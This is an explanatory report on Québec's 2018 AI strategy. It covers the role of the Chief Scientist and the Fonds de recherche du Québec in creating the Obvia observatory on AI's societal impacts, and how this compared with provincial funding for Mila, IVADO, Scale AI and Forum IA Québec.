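# Québec's Chief Scientist and the Fonds de recherche du Québec in the province's 2018 AI strategy

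## What was Québec's 2018 AI strategy, and who wrote it?

Québec's 2018 AI strategy is a plan of twelve recommendations for building up artificial intelligence research, training and business in the Canadian province of Québec. Its French title, *Stratégie pour l'essor de l'écosystème québécois en intelligence artificielle*, means roughly "strategy for the growth of Québec's AI ecosystem". A steering committee of business executives and university administrators wrote it in 2017 and 2018, after the province had promised $100 million for an AI "cluster", a group of laboratories, companies and investors working in one field. (All amounts are in Canadian dollars.) Most of the plan dealt with talent, companies and computing power, but one of its five parts covered responsible AI and the effects of AI on society. Much of the practical work on that part fell to the Chief Scientist of Québec, a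 public official outside the committee who advises the government on science and heads the province's research funding agency, the Fonds de recherche du Québec (FRQ).

### How the committee came about

In the mid-2010s, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Samsung, Facebook and other companies set up subsidiaries and laboratories in Montréal. The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, in *Investissements publics favorisant le développement et le déploiement responsables de l'IA* (2023), wrote that the quality of basic research in Québec's universities drew these companies, and that their arrival led to the province's first spending on AI. The Conseil exists to promote innovation, so it is not a neutral source, but the figures the province published at the time fit its account. The Gouvernement du Québec, in *100 millions de dollars pour la création de la grappe québécoise* (2017), counted more than 150 researchers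 and doctoral students at Université de Montréal and McGill University in fields related to deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. It called this the largest university concentration in the world. Google had just promised $4.5 million over three years for the work of eight Montréal researchers, and Microsoft $7 million over five years to the two universities.

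In its March 2017 budget, the province set aside $100 million over five years for the cluster. The economy and innovation ministry (from here on "the ministry", since its name has changed several times) then gave Université de Montréal the job of setting up a committee to work out how to invest the money. The premier's office announced the committee on 15 May 2017. Its co-chairs were Guy Breton, rector of Université de Montréal, and Pierre Boivin, head of the investment company Claridge.

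The government asked the committee for a strategic plan to stimulate AI research, operations research (the mathematics of planning and logistics), new companies and the use of AI across Québec. The committee was also to help define a Québec "vision" of AI that would strengthen the province's position within Canada. *Appui à la gestion des projets innovants en intelligence artificielle* (Sehi, 2022), a report on an internship at the ministry, adds that the committee had to coordinate with the federal government and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which runs the federal AI strategy, and encourage further private and public investment. The mandate announced by the premier's office did not cover ethics, regulation or harm to the public. Responsible AI entered the plan sometime in the following year.

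### Who sat on it

The list the government published in May 2017 has twelve members and five observers. Seven of the members, including Boivin, came from business. The others worked for the venture capital firm iNovia, the Caisse de dépôt et placement du Québec (the public body that invests the province's pension money), the software companies Coveo and PasswordBox (by then part of Intel), and the music company Stingray. Patrick Pichette sat as a company director and strategic adviser.

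The five university members held senior posts at four Montréal institutions. Breton and a vice-rector, Marie-Josée Hébert, came from Université de Montréal. The other three were research administrators, one each from McGill, the engineering school Polytechnique Montréal and the business school HEC Montréal. The government also named five observers: two assistant deputy ministers from the ministry, the McGill computer scientist Doina Precup, and the heads of the research organisations Mila (Yoshua Bengio) and IVADO (Gilles Savard).

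Rémi Quirion, the Chief Scientist, is not on the list in either capacity. Judging by affiliation, the list also includes nobody from an ethics centre, a trade union, a consumer group or a university outside Montréal. These absences don't suggest much hostility, since the government wanted a plan for an industrial and scientific cluster and chose people who ran companies, funds and laboratories. But nobody sat on the committee to address responsible AI, which matters to anyone reading the 2018 strategy as a document on that subject.

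Much of the strategy concerns Mila and IVADO. Mila began as a deep learning research centre at Université de Montréal. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Quebec* (Colleret and Gingras, 2020), a critical study of the province's AI organisations, Université de Montréal, McGill, Polytechnique and HEC incorporated Mila as a non-profit corporation in the summer of 2017. The committee's university members came from the same four institutions, and the committee was at work when Mila was incorporated. Critics later raised this overlap. Mila opened its own premises in Montréal in January 2019.

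IVADO is a university consortium for data science and AI. Université de Montréal, Polytechnique and HEC founded it with a federal research grant for a project that combined deep learning and optimisation. McGill and Université Laval, in Québec City, have since become partners (IVADO, 2025). Its industrial arm, IVADO Labs, is a separate non-profit founded in October 2017 to bring university expertise into companies. Besides Savard's observer seat, IVADO was tied to the committee through Robert Gagné, the member from HEC, who chaired IVADO's governing board.

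A third organisation, Scale AI, arose from a federal competition, not from the committee's work. In 2017 the federal government invited industry-led groups to propose innovation "superclusters". Private partners had to match the public money, and each group had to include at least one university. The government chose five groups nationwide, including Scale AI in Montréal, which supports the use of AI in supply chains in sectors such as retail, manufacturing and transport. Québec later added its own funding.

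### Five orientations and twelve recommendations

The committee submitted its report on 27 May 2018. Dominique Anglade, the minister of economy, science and innovation, presented it with the committee on 21 June. The government's announcement included the report's five headings, which the committee called strategic orientations. Sehi reproduced the twelve recommendations that fell under them. The recommendations are given here in shortened English.

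| Orientation | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| 1. Secure the growth and permanence of academic AI research in Québec | 1. Attract more researchers in fields where Québec could lead the world. 2. Ensure a flow of graduate students, local and foreign, in AI and related fields. |
| 2. Develop talent in the digital sciences to meet Québec's needs | 3. Keep a full and current picture of skills, gaps and openings through a "talent watch". 4. Help colleges and universities update their courses. 5. Promote mathematical literacy and wider access to science. |
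| 3. Speed up the development and adoption of AI throughout the economy | 6. Support Québec companies that design AI, especially start-ups, so that they grow and stay. 7. Support future users of AI in the private sector. 8. Make the government and state-owned companies exemplary users of AI. |
| 4. Develop an international centre of expertise on responsible AI and the impacts of AI | 9. Give lasting support to current efforts on responsible AI, and prepare to bring the emerging consensus into Québec's public policy. |
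| 5. Support the structures that serve the ecosystem | 10. Give AI and data science groups the computing power and expertise they need. 11. Mandate a permanent "IA Québec" with a secretariat to keep watch and help coordinate the field. 12. Make information on resources easier to find through a common showcase. |

Several of the recommendations rest on the same economic argument, which the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec later spelled out. Strong university research (recommendation 1) gives local companies the knowledge to build advanced products, and training (3 and 4) gives them staff. Support for companies that use AI (7) raises demand within Québec, which should lead the local companies that recommendation 6 is meant to keep in the province to supply more. The companies using AI, especially smaller ones, also become more productive. Computing power and a coordinating secretariat (10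 and 11) serve everyone involved. Sehi describes the recommendations as a bid to make Québec's AI ecosystem the most important in North America, a goal that a provincial economic advisory council had urged the government to adopt in September 2017.

The fourth orientation is somewhat separate from this chain. The Gouvernement du Québec's *Rapport du Comité d'orientation de la grappe en intelligence artificielle* (2018) states its aim as establishing in Québec "un pôle d'expertise international sur l'intelligence artificielle responsable et ses impacts sociétaux", an international centre of expertise on responsible AI and its effects on society. Sehi's version differs slightly, using "developing" instead of "establishing" and omitting "societal". In both versions, the goal is to build expertise. The fourth orientation is also the only one with a single recommendation.

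In Recommendation 9, the committee called for continuity in work on responsible AI that others had already begun, and for the province to prepare to turn an emerging consensus into policy. A funder can provide the continuity, but only ministers and legislators can prepare the policy, which also depends on a consensus emerging. The committee did not propose what the policy should contain. The twelve recommendations, as Sehi reproduces them, include no regulator, compulsory testing of AI systems or right of complaint for people harmed by a system. Recommendation 11 mentions keeping watch, but the proposed secretariat would have followed developments in the AI sector and helped the sector's members work together. Forum IA Québec, a non-profit created in 2020, has a similar coordinating role.

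### What the government had decided

The 2018 strategy was a set of recommendations written by the committee, not government policy. Some later writers credit the ministry as its author because the ministry published it. Colleret and Gingras rightly describe the committee as an advisory council. By their account, it proposed that $80 million of the $100 million go to Mila. Its recommendations were not binding, and it had no power to spend the money itself.

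In June 2018, Anglade thanked the committee for recommendations that would help create a dynamic business environment. The Gouvernement du Québec added that the committee would continue working in the following weeks to implement the recommendations "retenues par le gouvernement" (accepted by the government), but the announcement did not identify them. The two firm decisions on record that day, the $100 million and the creation of the committee, were both more than a year old.

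Later decisions came piecemeal, through budgets and grants. Some came from the Coalition avenir Québec, which won power after the strategy appeared and announced its own AI spending in March 2019. In 2023 the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec judged that most of the recommendations had been carried out, with either the original $100 million or later provincial and federal money. Its evidence was a list of sums paid to organisations and programmes. That is reasonable evidence for recommendations to support researchers, companies or computing, but much weaker evidence for the second half of recommendation 9, since a grant to study responsible AI can be paid in full without any change in public policy.

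### The Chief Scientist and the FRQ

The Chief Scientist was a standing adviser to the minister who received the committee's report. The office had existed since 2011, and Quirion was its first holder. *An Act respecting the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur* (Québec Official Publisher, 2013) governed the post in 2017 and 2018. Under the Act, the government chooses the Chief Scientist from at least three candidates approved by a selection committee, for a renewable term of up to five years, and sets the post's pay and conditions. The Chief Scientist advises the minister on the development of research and science, and works to enhance Québec's scientific standing under a mandate from the minister. The post originally came under the minister for higher education and research, but by the time of the strategy, science belonged to Anglade's economy portfolio and the Chief Scientist reported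 to her.

The second half of the Chief Scientist's job is overseeing research funding. In 2018 the FRQ consisted of three legally separate funds, one for nature and technology, one for health, and one for society and culture, which covers the social sciences and humanities. Each had its own board and scientific director, and the Chief Scientist chaired all three boards. This mattered because questions such as how AI affects work or medical care fall across those divisions.

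*An Act to amend mainly the Act respecting the Ministère de l'Économie* (Québec Official Publisher, 2024) has since merged the three funds into one, effective 1 June 2024. The new FRQ has a single board, whose chair is not its chief executive (Scientifique en chef du Québec, 2025). The Chief Scientist is now the chief executive. Quirion left in 2026, and the ecological economist Jérôme Dupras took over on 15 June (Chief Scientist of Québec, office web page). Dupras was still in the post in late October, when *Le scientifique en chef du Québec en visite à l'Université Laval* (ULaval nouvelles, 2026) covered a stop on his tour of the province's universities and colleges.

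The 2024 Act is also useful for understanding the earlier period because it details the FRQ's role. The FRQ may give grants and bursaries, spread knowledge, form partnerships with universities, companies and government departments, and offer an opinion on matters the minister submits to it. It must send the minister a yearly plan for approval, and the minister also approves the criteria and financial limits of each funding programme. Under the Act, the Chief Scientist exercises the functions of the office "with the independence they require", but also in accordance with the minister's mandate.

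None of these functions includes the power to license an AI system, inspect one or order a company to withdraw it. The only offence in the FRQ's part of the Act is giving false or misleading information to obtain funding, which carries a fine of up to $5,000. The three older funds were also granting bodies, and the Gouvernement du Québec described them that way when it proposed the merger in *Dépôt du projet de loi modifiant la Loi sur le ministère* (2024). Quirion could therefore fund research on what AI does to people, bring researchers together and present their findings to ministers. By May 2018, when the committee submitted its report, the FRQ and the ministry had already invited universities to propose an observatory for that work (Scientifique en chef du Québec, 2018).

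## What was the Chief Scientist asked to do about AI's ethical and societal issues, and what did he do?

Nobody appears to have publicly given the Chief Scientist a formal mandate on AI ethics. In the 2017–2018 annual report of the Chief Scientist of Québec (2018), Quirion called AI the topic of the year and described his office's work on it, but he cited no letter, decree or instruction from the minister. By his account, the FRQ itself "launched the idea" of an observatory, or research centre, on the societal impacts of AI and digital technologies. The observatory, now called Obvia, also credits the FRQ with the initiative.

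The steering committee did not ask him either. Recommendation 9, as Sehi reproduces it, does not assign the work on responsible AI to anyone. The Gouvernement du Québec did not mention the Chief Scientist or the FRQ when it presented the committee's report in June 2018.

The minister may have asked privately. She or her officials must have approved of the observatory by May 2018, when her ministry joined the FRQ in inviting proposals for it, but nothing in Quirion's accounts points to an earlier request.

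He did have a broad job description. Quirion (2018) listed his duties in *Les impacts de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique*, slides for a talk in Liège, Belgium, on 31 May 2018. He advised the economy minister, the premier's office and departments from health to public security, and promoted science abroad and among the public. As head of the three funds, he was also to develop research across disciplines on four large challenges: demographic change, climate change, AI and digital technology, and creativity and entrepreneurship. In the annual report, he described the province's research and innovation strategy as supporting work on all of these except AI. Quirion and the FRQ probably added AI to an existing list, as their general mandate allowed.

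### Quirion's reasons

He made his fullest case for the work in his Liège talk. He was speaking to a congress on the public, social and cooperative economy, and much of the talk was about AI's promise for Québec. Three of the four challenges he listed were about growing the field: recruiting talent, keeping university researchers from leaving for companies, and building up a complete set of universities and small and large firms. The fourth was that AI also had worrying consequences for jobs, security, democracy, ethics and privacy.

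His main example was Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had obtained the personal data of 75 million Facebook users, by his figure. He said the affair called for vigilance and for ethical limits on how people develop and use AI. He asked what values developers build into transport algorithms and how systems come to be biased by gender, ethnic origin or age. He also asked what the job market would look like in ten years and whether AI would widen the gaps between countries and between social groups. He said the observatory started from the premise that AI affects every sector of society, which fit his role overseeing all three funds.

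He also argued in the annual report that Québec stood out for its AI research and for its ethical and social concern about how people apply AI. In a March 2018 news release by the Fonds de recherche du Québec (2018), he presented the observatory as proof that Québec meant to lead in socially responsible AI.

These arguments support a research centre to different degrees. A visible international centre is a good way to raise Québec's standing, but the case for one is weaker if the aim is to prevent another Cambridge Analytica, because that affair centred on the misuse of personal data, which a privacy regulator can investigate and a research centre can only study. Quirion argued for what a research funder could supply, and did not claim that research would be enough.

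### The 2017 forum and the Montréal Declaration

On 2 and 3 November 2017, more than 400 people attended the Forum on the Socially Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence at the Palais des congrès, Montréal's convention centre. The speakers included Yochai Benkler of Harvard, Hugo Larochelle of Google Brain and Yoshua Bengio of Mila. The forum aimed to open a space for public reflection, make politicians and industry aware of the social questions AI raises, and promote work across disciplines.

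Accounts differ slightly on who led the forum. In the annual report, Quirion described the FRQ as the host and Université de Montréal as a partner, but in Liège he called the university the organiser and the FRQ a collaborator. Dilhac and Abrassart (2018), in *Démarche et méthodologie*, credit the two institutions jointly with the idea of the forum. They attribute its best-known result, the Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI, to the university's organising committee.

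The Declaration is a set of ethical principles. The organisers presented a first draft at the close of the forum, built on seven values such as autonomy, justice and privacy. The university and the FRQ then opened it to public discussion. More than 500 people took part, many of them in about fifteen workshops between February and October 2018. Participants used scenarios to identify ethical problems that might arise by 2025 in a field such as health, policing or work. They then proposed ways to deal with these problems in 2018 to 2020, such as a certificate, a mediator, a standard or a public policy. The final text has ten principles, including prudence and environmental sustainability, which were not among the draft's values.

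The FRQ helped start this process but does not seem to have written any of the text. Dilhac and Abrassart list the ten members of the forum's scientific committee, eight of them from Université de Montréal, and the nine people who drafted the first version. They list no FRQ affiliation for anyone in either group.

The participants wanted much more than a research programme. Participants at every workshop table agreed on three priorities: legal provisions, training for everyone, and independent bodies or people to manage AI. The Declaration's policy recommendations, which Sehi also lists, include an independent organisation for monitoring and citizen consultation, and a policy for auditing and certifying AI systems. The FRQ could fund only the monitoring, the consultation and some of the training.

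Skeptical members of the public asked whether writing ethical principles for AI amounted to endorsing it, and whether public institutions were able or willing to regulate such profitable technologies. Dilhac and Abrassart replied that criticism alone would neither stop innovation nor change its course, and that the critics should take part in the deliberation. That is a fair reason to attend a workshop, but it doesn't answer the doubt about public institutions, since somebody with legal authority still has to adopt what the workshops propose. Dilhac and Abrassart largely accepted this. They wanted the debate to move to where political and regulatory decisions are made, and a permanent institution to continue the consultation.

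### From the workshop to the call for proposals

By the spring of 2018 the FRQ planned to create a permanent observatory but had not yet designed it. On 27 March it held a workshop with Université de Montréal, again at the Palais des congrès. Nearly 100 people came (Quirion, speaking in Liège, said nearly 90), from all of Québec's universities, government departments, civil society organisations and the AI sector. They discussed the observatory's mandate, model, governance, funding and international dimension, and which sectors and issues it should take up first.

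The mandate was still undecided, and the FRQ consulted mainly the universities about it, which were also the likely applicants for the money. Research funders often consult this way, but it meant that future grant holders helped shape the terms of the grant.

Marie-Josée Hébert, the Université de Montréal vice-rector on the steering committee, spoke for the workshop alongside Quirion in the FRQ's news release, which gave both her titles. She argued that AI could benefit society only with the help of researchers in the humanities and social sciences, and that the observatory would bring them together with Québec's AI specialists. She had also served on the forum's scientific committee, as had Bengio and Doina Precup, two of the steering committee's observers. The steering committee almost certainly knew about the observatory, and some of the committee's ideas may have reached the FRQ through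 these three.

Quirion and the FRQ launched the call for proposals with the ministry on 4 May 2018, about three weeks before the steering committee submitted its report, so the FRQ cannot have been carrying out recommendation 9 when it planned the observatory. The committee seems instead to have been endorsing work that the FRQ and Université de Montréal had already begun, and asking that it last. The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec later counted the observatory's funding among the investments that put the 2018 strategy into effect. This is reasonable for the funding, which the FRQ awarded after the committee had reported, but the idea for the observatory predates the report.

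Quirion said in Liège that the call was for an observatory that would unite Québec's AI researchers and support the province's AI innovation sector on social questions. Its activities would be monitoring, research, governance, training and knowledge sharing, to help decision-makers, inform public policy and keep up a dialogue with citizens. From the start, then, the FRQ wanted the observatory to help the sector whose effects it would study. The Ville de Montréal, in a notice based on the FRQ's own text, described the observatory's ultimate purpose as supporting "the AI innovation ecosystem from a social perspective".

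### Université Laval's bid and the launch

Université Laval submitted the winning bid. François Laviolette, who directed the university's big data research centre, said Laval already had strong researchers in the field but had only recently organised itself around the observatory. The university did not mention rival bids or the reasons for the choice in its announcements. Laval was to lead for five years, after which the partner institutions would take turns. The partners included the four Montréal institutions behind Mila.

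The Coalition avenir Québec won the election of 1 October 2018, between the call and the observatory's launch, and Quirion began reporting to a new economy minister, Pierre Fitzgibbon. In his next annual report, the Chief Scientist of Québec (2019) wrote that the new government had said from the start that it would continue its predecessor's research and innovation strategy. The observatory went ahead about a month later than planned.

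Quirion announced the observatory on 3 December 2018 in front of almost 200 people at a Montréal forum called "Faire face à l'intelligence artificielle" (facing artificial intelligence). Its head was Lyse Langlois, a professor of industrial relations who also directed Laval's institute of applied ethics. The funding was $7.5 million over five years. According to CIRANO (2018), a Montréal research centre that joined as a partner, the FRQ provided it in partnership with the ministry, at $1.5 million a year. *International Observatory on the Societal Impacts of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Technologies* (2018), Université Laval's launch announcement, gives the number of researchers as nearly 160. Split evenly, the funding would have been about $9,400 a year for each of them, which is enough to run a network and seed some projects but not to employ many people full-time.

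### How the observatory was meant to work

Langlois (2023), in *Observatoire sur les impacts sociaux de l'IA et du numérique*, slides that must date from before the work began in summer 2019, gave the observatory four functions: monitoring and surveys, research and creation, deliberation, and public policy. Research fell under eight themes:

- health
- industry, work and employment
- education, citizenship, families and Indigenous communities
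- cities, transport, the environment and natural resources
- arts, media and culture
- law, security and the fight against crime and corruption
- ethics, governance and democracy
- international relations and human rights

Langlois gave a sample question for each theme. Some were broad, such as how AI would change workers' tasks in Québec's main industries. Others came close to regulation, such as how to guarantee the security and integrity of algorithms and the databases behind them, and how to make sure that public bodies use AI responsibly. The observatory could research such questions and recommend answers. CIRANO lists public consultation and recommendations on policy and law among the observatory's mandates, but not the inspection of particular systems.

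The slides list nearly 90 Québec organisations as members or partners, including Mila and IVADO, large companies such as Google, IBM and Thales, and the start-up Element AI. The list also includes a public service union, the Commission d'accès à l'information (Québec's privacy regulator), several cities, and civil society groups such as the Institut du Nouveau Monde, which organises public debates. The group was much wider than the steering committee, but Langlois did not set out what the partners could decide. In its launch announcement, Université Laval promised a governance structure open to everyone with advanced knowledge of how digital technology is produced or used. That is an odd requirement for a body concerned with AI's effects on society, because people affected by AI, such as someone refused a loan by an algorithm, may not have that knowledge.

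The observatory's own first statement of purpose was more critical than the FRQ's. In its *Appel à projets innovants (2019-2022)* (2019), a call offering researchers $500,000 over three years, Obvia based its work on "une interrogation critique" (a critical questioning) of technological innovations, with the aim of helping to define the common good they should serve. A centre can question a technology and still support the sector that makes it, but the two tasks conflict when the research suggests that a product should not be in use at all.

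Quirion also gave the observatory a chance to address politicians. He already ran "science breakfasts" at the National Assembly, Québec's legislature, which were open to members, chiefs of staff and deputy ministers. In March 2019 he devoted one to AI, with Langlois and the head of CIRANO, Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin, as speakers. Bengio spoke at another in June. The breakfasts were a direct way for Quirion to carry out his advisory role, but his annual report does not record any decision that followed.

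### The world AI organisation

The observatory is easy to confuse with a second project from the same months, a "world organisation" for AI in Montréal. In its budget of 27 March 2018, the day of the FRQ's workshop, the province gave Montréal International $5 million to help set up that organisation. Montréal International is the agency that promotes the city to foreign investors and international organisations.

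This was to be a body of governments. According to the budget text that Quirion quoted in Liège, its member states would use it to reach consensus on norms and practices for governing AI. It would also bring together companies, scientists and civil society to follow new trends and problems. The observatory, by contrast, was a network of researchers with a Québec funder that produced knowledge and advice. Quirion expected the two to complement each other. They also had different sponsors within the government, since the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec attributes the $5 million to the international relations ministry.

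The world organisation was not created in that form. In its place, the governments of Canada and Québec announced in September 2019 an international centre of expertise in Montréal, according to a federal news release (Innovation, Sciences et Développement économique Canada, *Le gouvernement du Canada et le gouvernement du Québec annoncent la création*, 2019). The centre fell under the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative that grew out of a joint declaration by Canada and France. Ottawa promised up to $10 million over five years on top of Québec's $5 million. The centre was to contribute to responsible AI and analyse ways to strengthen Canada's capacity to commercialise and adopt the technology. The governments named the observatory as one of the bodies that would support the centre.

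## How did this work relate to public money for Mila, IVADO and Forum IA Québec?

The province funded the observatory and the AI institutes separately, though the same ministry was responsible for both. The economy minister made the grants to Mila and IVADO Labs with cabinet approval, while the observatory's money came through the FRQ. Quirion did not distribute most of Québec's AI money, but the FRQ funded research chairs at IVADO.

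Writers have confused the funding amounts by using the same round figures for what the steering committee recommended, what ministers announced and what the cabinet authorised, and sometimes by adding federal money to provincial money.

### Mila

The committee recommended $80 million over five years for Mila, with $65 million first and another $15 million dependent on milestones. On 9 July 2018, less than three weeks after the strategy came out, Mila (2018) announced that the province would allocate "up to $80M", as the committee had proposed. Boivin, the committee's co-chair, was by then chair of Mila's board. He repeated the figure in a January 2019 news release on the opening of Mila's premises (Mila, 2019).

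Colleret and Gingras, relying on a Radio-Canada report of the opening, instead put the provincial commitment at about $100 million. They added $44 million in federal money from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, for a total of $144 million, while Boivin's figures add up to $124 million. The higher provincial figure probably comes from confusing Mila's share with the $100 million that the province had promised for the whole cluster in 2017. Lomazzi, Lavoie-Moore and Gélinas (2019), in *Financer l'intelligence artificielle, quelles retombées économiques et sociales pour le Québec*, a critical note for the research institute IRIS, wrote that the committee wanted Mila and IVADO to share $100 million, which would fit with $80 million for Mila and $20 million for IVADO.

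The Gazette officielle du Québec's *Décret 301-2019* (2019) and the decree printed after it, both dated 27 March 2019, authorised grants of up to $35 million for IVADO Labs and up to $32.5 million for Mila. The cabinet charged both to the 2018–19 fiscal year, which ended four days later. Henderson (2019) reported in *CAQ delivers “pragmatic” inaugural Budget with a focus on artificial intelligence* that both grants were part of a $100 million package for AI research in the new government's first budget. The rest went to Scale AI ($15 million) and to Prompt ($17.5 million), which funds joint research by companies and universities.

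Mila's $32.5 million is half of the $65 million that was to come first, so it looks like an instalment on the $80 million rather than an addition to it. In Mila's *Rapport annuel 2018* (2020), Boivin counted it among the commitments the ministry had confirmed. It is less clear whether Mila ever received the remaining $47.5 million. Years later, BetaKit's *Québec government invests $36 million to sustain Mila’s AI research* still described the $80 million as a pledge of "up to" that amount.

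Mila's more recent provincial money comes from Québec's 2022–2027 research and innovation strategy, a $7.5 billion plan. According to the Gouvernement du Québec's *Encadrement de l'intelligence artificielle (IA)* (2023), the plan has $217.2 million for AI, including $125 million in additional money. In April 2023, Mila got $21 million over three years, or $7 million a year, which is less than half the yearly rate of the 2018 pledge. Ottawa had by then committed more than $400 million to renewing the national AI strategy, according to Mila's *Un pôle mondial d’intelligence artificielle au Québec* (2021), and this may have eased the pressure on the province. In February 2026, the province announced another $36 million for research, training and recruitment. Mila (2026) did not specify how many years this covers.

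Ministers also changed how they described the money. The 2019 decree funded Mila's operations and the growth of the cluster. The Gouvernement du Québec's announcement *Intelligence artificielle (IA)* (2023) described the new grant in its title as support for ethical and responsible research. But the grant was also for training people, attracting talent and getting companies to adopt AI faster, and the province did not divide the $21 million among these aims. Fitzgibbon, still the minister, said that responsible AI was essential if the public was to accept the technology and companies were to use it. He may well be right, but this means the government valued responsible AI partly as a way to sell more AI. Mila's chief executive, Valérie Pisano, made a similar argument in 2026 when she called responsible AI "a unique competitive advantage".

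### IVADO, IVADO Labs and Scale AI

IVADO has relied mainly on federal money. It began with a grant of more than $93 million from the Canada First Research Excellence Fund, which Lomazzi and colleagues called a record for the university sector. In 2023 the same fund gave it another $124.5 million for a programme on "robust, reasoning and responsible" AI.

Québec's direct support for IVADO has been much smaller. The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec listed $3.4 million from a provincial plan for the digital economy. In May 2024 the province added $8 million until 2026 for collaborative research programmes and running costs. The Gouvernement du Québec's announcement, *Consolider l'écosystème québécois de l'intelligence artificielle* (2024), emphasised helping organisations that want to adopt AI and selling products that come out of research.

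The $35 million from 2019 went to IVADO Labs, the separate industrial arm, for AI projects in companies. Colleret and Gingras dated this grant to 2019–20, but the decree put it a year earlier. According to the trade publication ActuIA, IVADO Labs has since put $18 million into 43 adoption projects, with a total investment of $51 million.

Scale AI also received far more from Ottawa than from Québec. The federal government gave it $230 million. According to Lomazzi and colleagues, Québec had promised $60 million by March 2019 to increase the project's benefits within the province, and its employment ministry later added $23.4 million for training workers. Mila's 2021 brief lists $313 million for Scale AI and talent development as a single entry, which is almost exactly the sum of these three amounts. Nearly three-quarters of that money was federal, though a reader could easily take it for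 provincial money.

The FRQ's own contribution to IVADO was three research chairs in diversity and equity in data science, each worth $500,000 over five years. It named the chairholders in April 2019. Their subject was closer to the observatory's work than to IVADO's industrial projects. Together the chairs cost $300,000 a year, too little to make IVADO dependent on the FRQ, but the FRQ was now funding both the observatory and one of the AI organisations whose field the observatory studied.

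That double role grew in September 2023, when the ministry gave $9 million to the FRQ's health fund for a programme on the adoption of AI in hospitals and other health institutions, as announced in the Gouvernement du Québec's *Intelligence artificielle en santé* (2023). The grant was larger than the observatory's funding for its first five years. The programme's purpose was to bring AI into the health system, though research on adoption can include research on harm.

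### Forum IA Québec

Forum IA Québec did not yet exist in 2018. The committee had only proposed, in recommendation 11, a permanent "IA Québec" with a secretariat. The Forum started in April 2020 with state support, nearly two years after the strategy came out and sixteen months after the observatory's launch. In any description of the province's support for "Mila, IVADO and Forum IA Québec" under the 2018 strategy, the Forum is a later result of the plan.

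The Forum did roughly what the committee had in mind. It brought AI organisations together around joint projects and made recommendations to the government. It also had the media company Tortoise include Québec in its index of AI ecosystems, where Québec ranked seventh. Its online directory, the Vitrine IA Québec, was built to help companies find suppliers, funding and advice, and closely matches recommendation 12, the common showcase.

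The Forum's cost is harder to establish. The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec wrote that the state supported the Forum's creation, but the Conseil did not give an amount, and its list of provincial AI spending omits the Forum. The Forum's head, Marie-Paule Jeansonne, spoke of a "small team", which suggests a budget well below those of Mila and IVADO.

In January 2023 the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec (2023) announced that it would absorb the Forum at the end of the month, mainly to speed up the adoption of AI by companies and the rest of society. Three months later the government asked the enlarged Conseil to run a consultation on how to govern AI, and named Quirion, the Chief Scientist, as one of the leaders of its working groups. He had no evident part in setting up the Forum itself.

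### How much went to responsible AI?

The $80 million pledged to Mila over five years averaged $16 million a year, not counting any federal money. This was more than ten times the observatory's $1.5 million a year.

Mila's size and costs explain part of the gap. Mila counted 306 researchers, including students, in March 2019. It had about $52,000 a year in pledged provincial money per researcher, against about $9,400 at the observatory. Mila also had to pay for things such as applied research teams and computing, which social scientists and lawyers need less of. These are good reasons for Mila to get more, but they don't show that the observatory had enough for its broad remit.

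The 2019 budget is another useful comparison. It had $329.3 million for AI over about five years, in six parts:

- $100 million for research activities, the package that included Mila and IVADO Labs
- $79.3 million for technologies that support AI
- $65 million to encourage companies and public bodies to adopt AI
- $38 million to attract researchers
- $34.5 million for computing power
- $12.5 million for training

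None of the six was for responsible AI, but Quirion told Henderson that the province's AI investments included a focus on social impact, and that the observatory would guide it. He also thought the total was modest by world standards, saying that Québec's yearly spending "wouldn't last a month at Google". He said most AI funding at the time was for applied research. The observatory could guide that spending only by persuasion, because the ministry chose the recipients.

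The most complete provincial list is the one that the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec drew up in October 2023, partly from ministry data.

| Recipient or purpose | $ millions |
|---|---|
| AI and supporting technologies, 2019–20 budget | 402.1 |
| AI measures in the 2022–2027 strategy | 125.0 |
| Scale AI, IVADO Labs and the INVEST.AI adoption programme | 95.0 |
| Scale AI, from the employment ministry | 23.4 |
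| Centre de recherche informatique de Montréal (CRIM), a computer research centre | 20.0 |
| Next AI and Creative Destruction Lab, two start-up programmes | 10.0 |
| The observatory | 7.5 |
| World AI organisation in Montréal | 5.0 |
| IVADO, digital economy plan | 3.4 |
| **Sum** | **691.4** |

The Conseil put the total at about $800 million, probably by adding the original $100 million from 2017, which brings the sum to $791.4 million. The list may count some money twice, because the $95 million looks like the $60 million for Scale AI plus the $35 million for IVADO Labs, and the IVADO Labs money was already in the 2019 budget. The list also leaves out tax credits and a $250 million AI investment fund at the Caisse de dépôt. The observatory's share is about 1 percent of either total, and correcting these problems would not change it much.

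The one percent does not cover all responsible AI, which also includes some of Mila's and IVADO's work and the FRQ's three chairs. The province also funds "trustworthy" AI under its 2022–2027 strategy. In June 2023 it granted CRIM up to $4.5 million for Confiance IA, according to the Gouvernement du Québec's *Stratégie québécoise de recherche et d'investissement en innovation 2022-2027 (SQRI2)* (2023). Confiance IA aimed to remove obstacles to the industrial use of AI, so whether it counts depends on what one means by responsible. The Conseil set out to determine what share of public investment in the private sector was reserved for responsible AI, but it described individual efforts and gave no percentage. The ministry did not treat responsible AI as a spending category, so there were probably no figures to add up.

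### Did the grants carry ethical conditions?

This work was mostly unconnected to public funding. The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec found that responsible AI was not a criterion in the province's decisions about AI investment. Organisations that took the ministry's money did not have to report on whether they followed AI-specific principles such as those in the Montréal Declaration. The ministry did consider general ethical issues when it judged applications, and could reject a problematic project as ineligible. Because this check took place at the application stage, it would catch an openly objectionable project more easily than a system that turned out to discriminate once a company had built it.

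Funding agreements governed the grants to the large organisations. The IVADO Labs decree has no ethical condition and leaves the terms to an agreement between the minister and the organisation. That agreement could have included an ethical condition, but the Conseil's finding makes this unlikely. According to the Conseil, the agreements set out activities, mandates and eligible expenses, and the recipients decided how to use the money within those limits. In their annual reports, the recipients mostly counted activities, such as projects supported or companies helped, and wrote little about the effects on anyone else.

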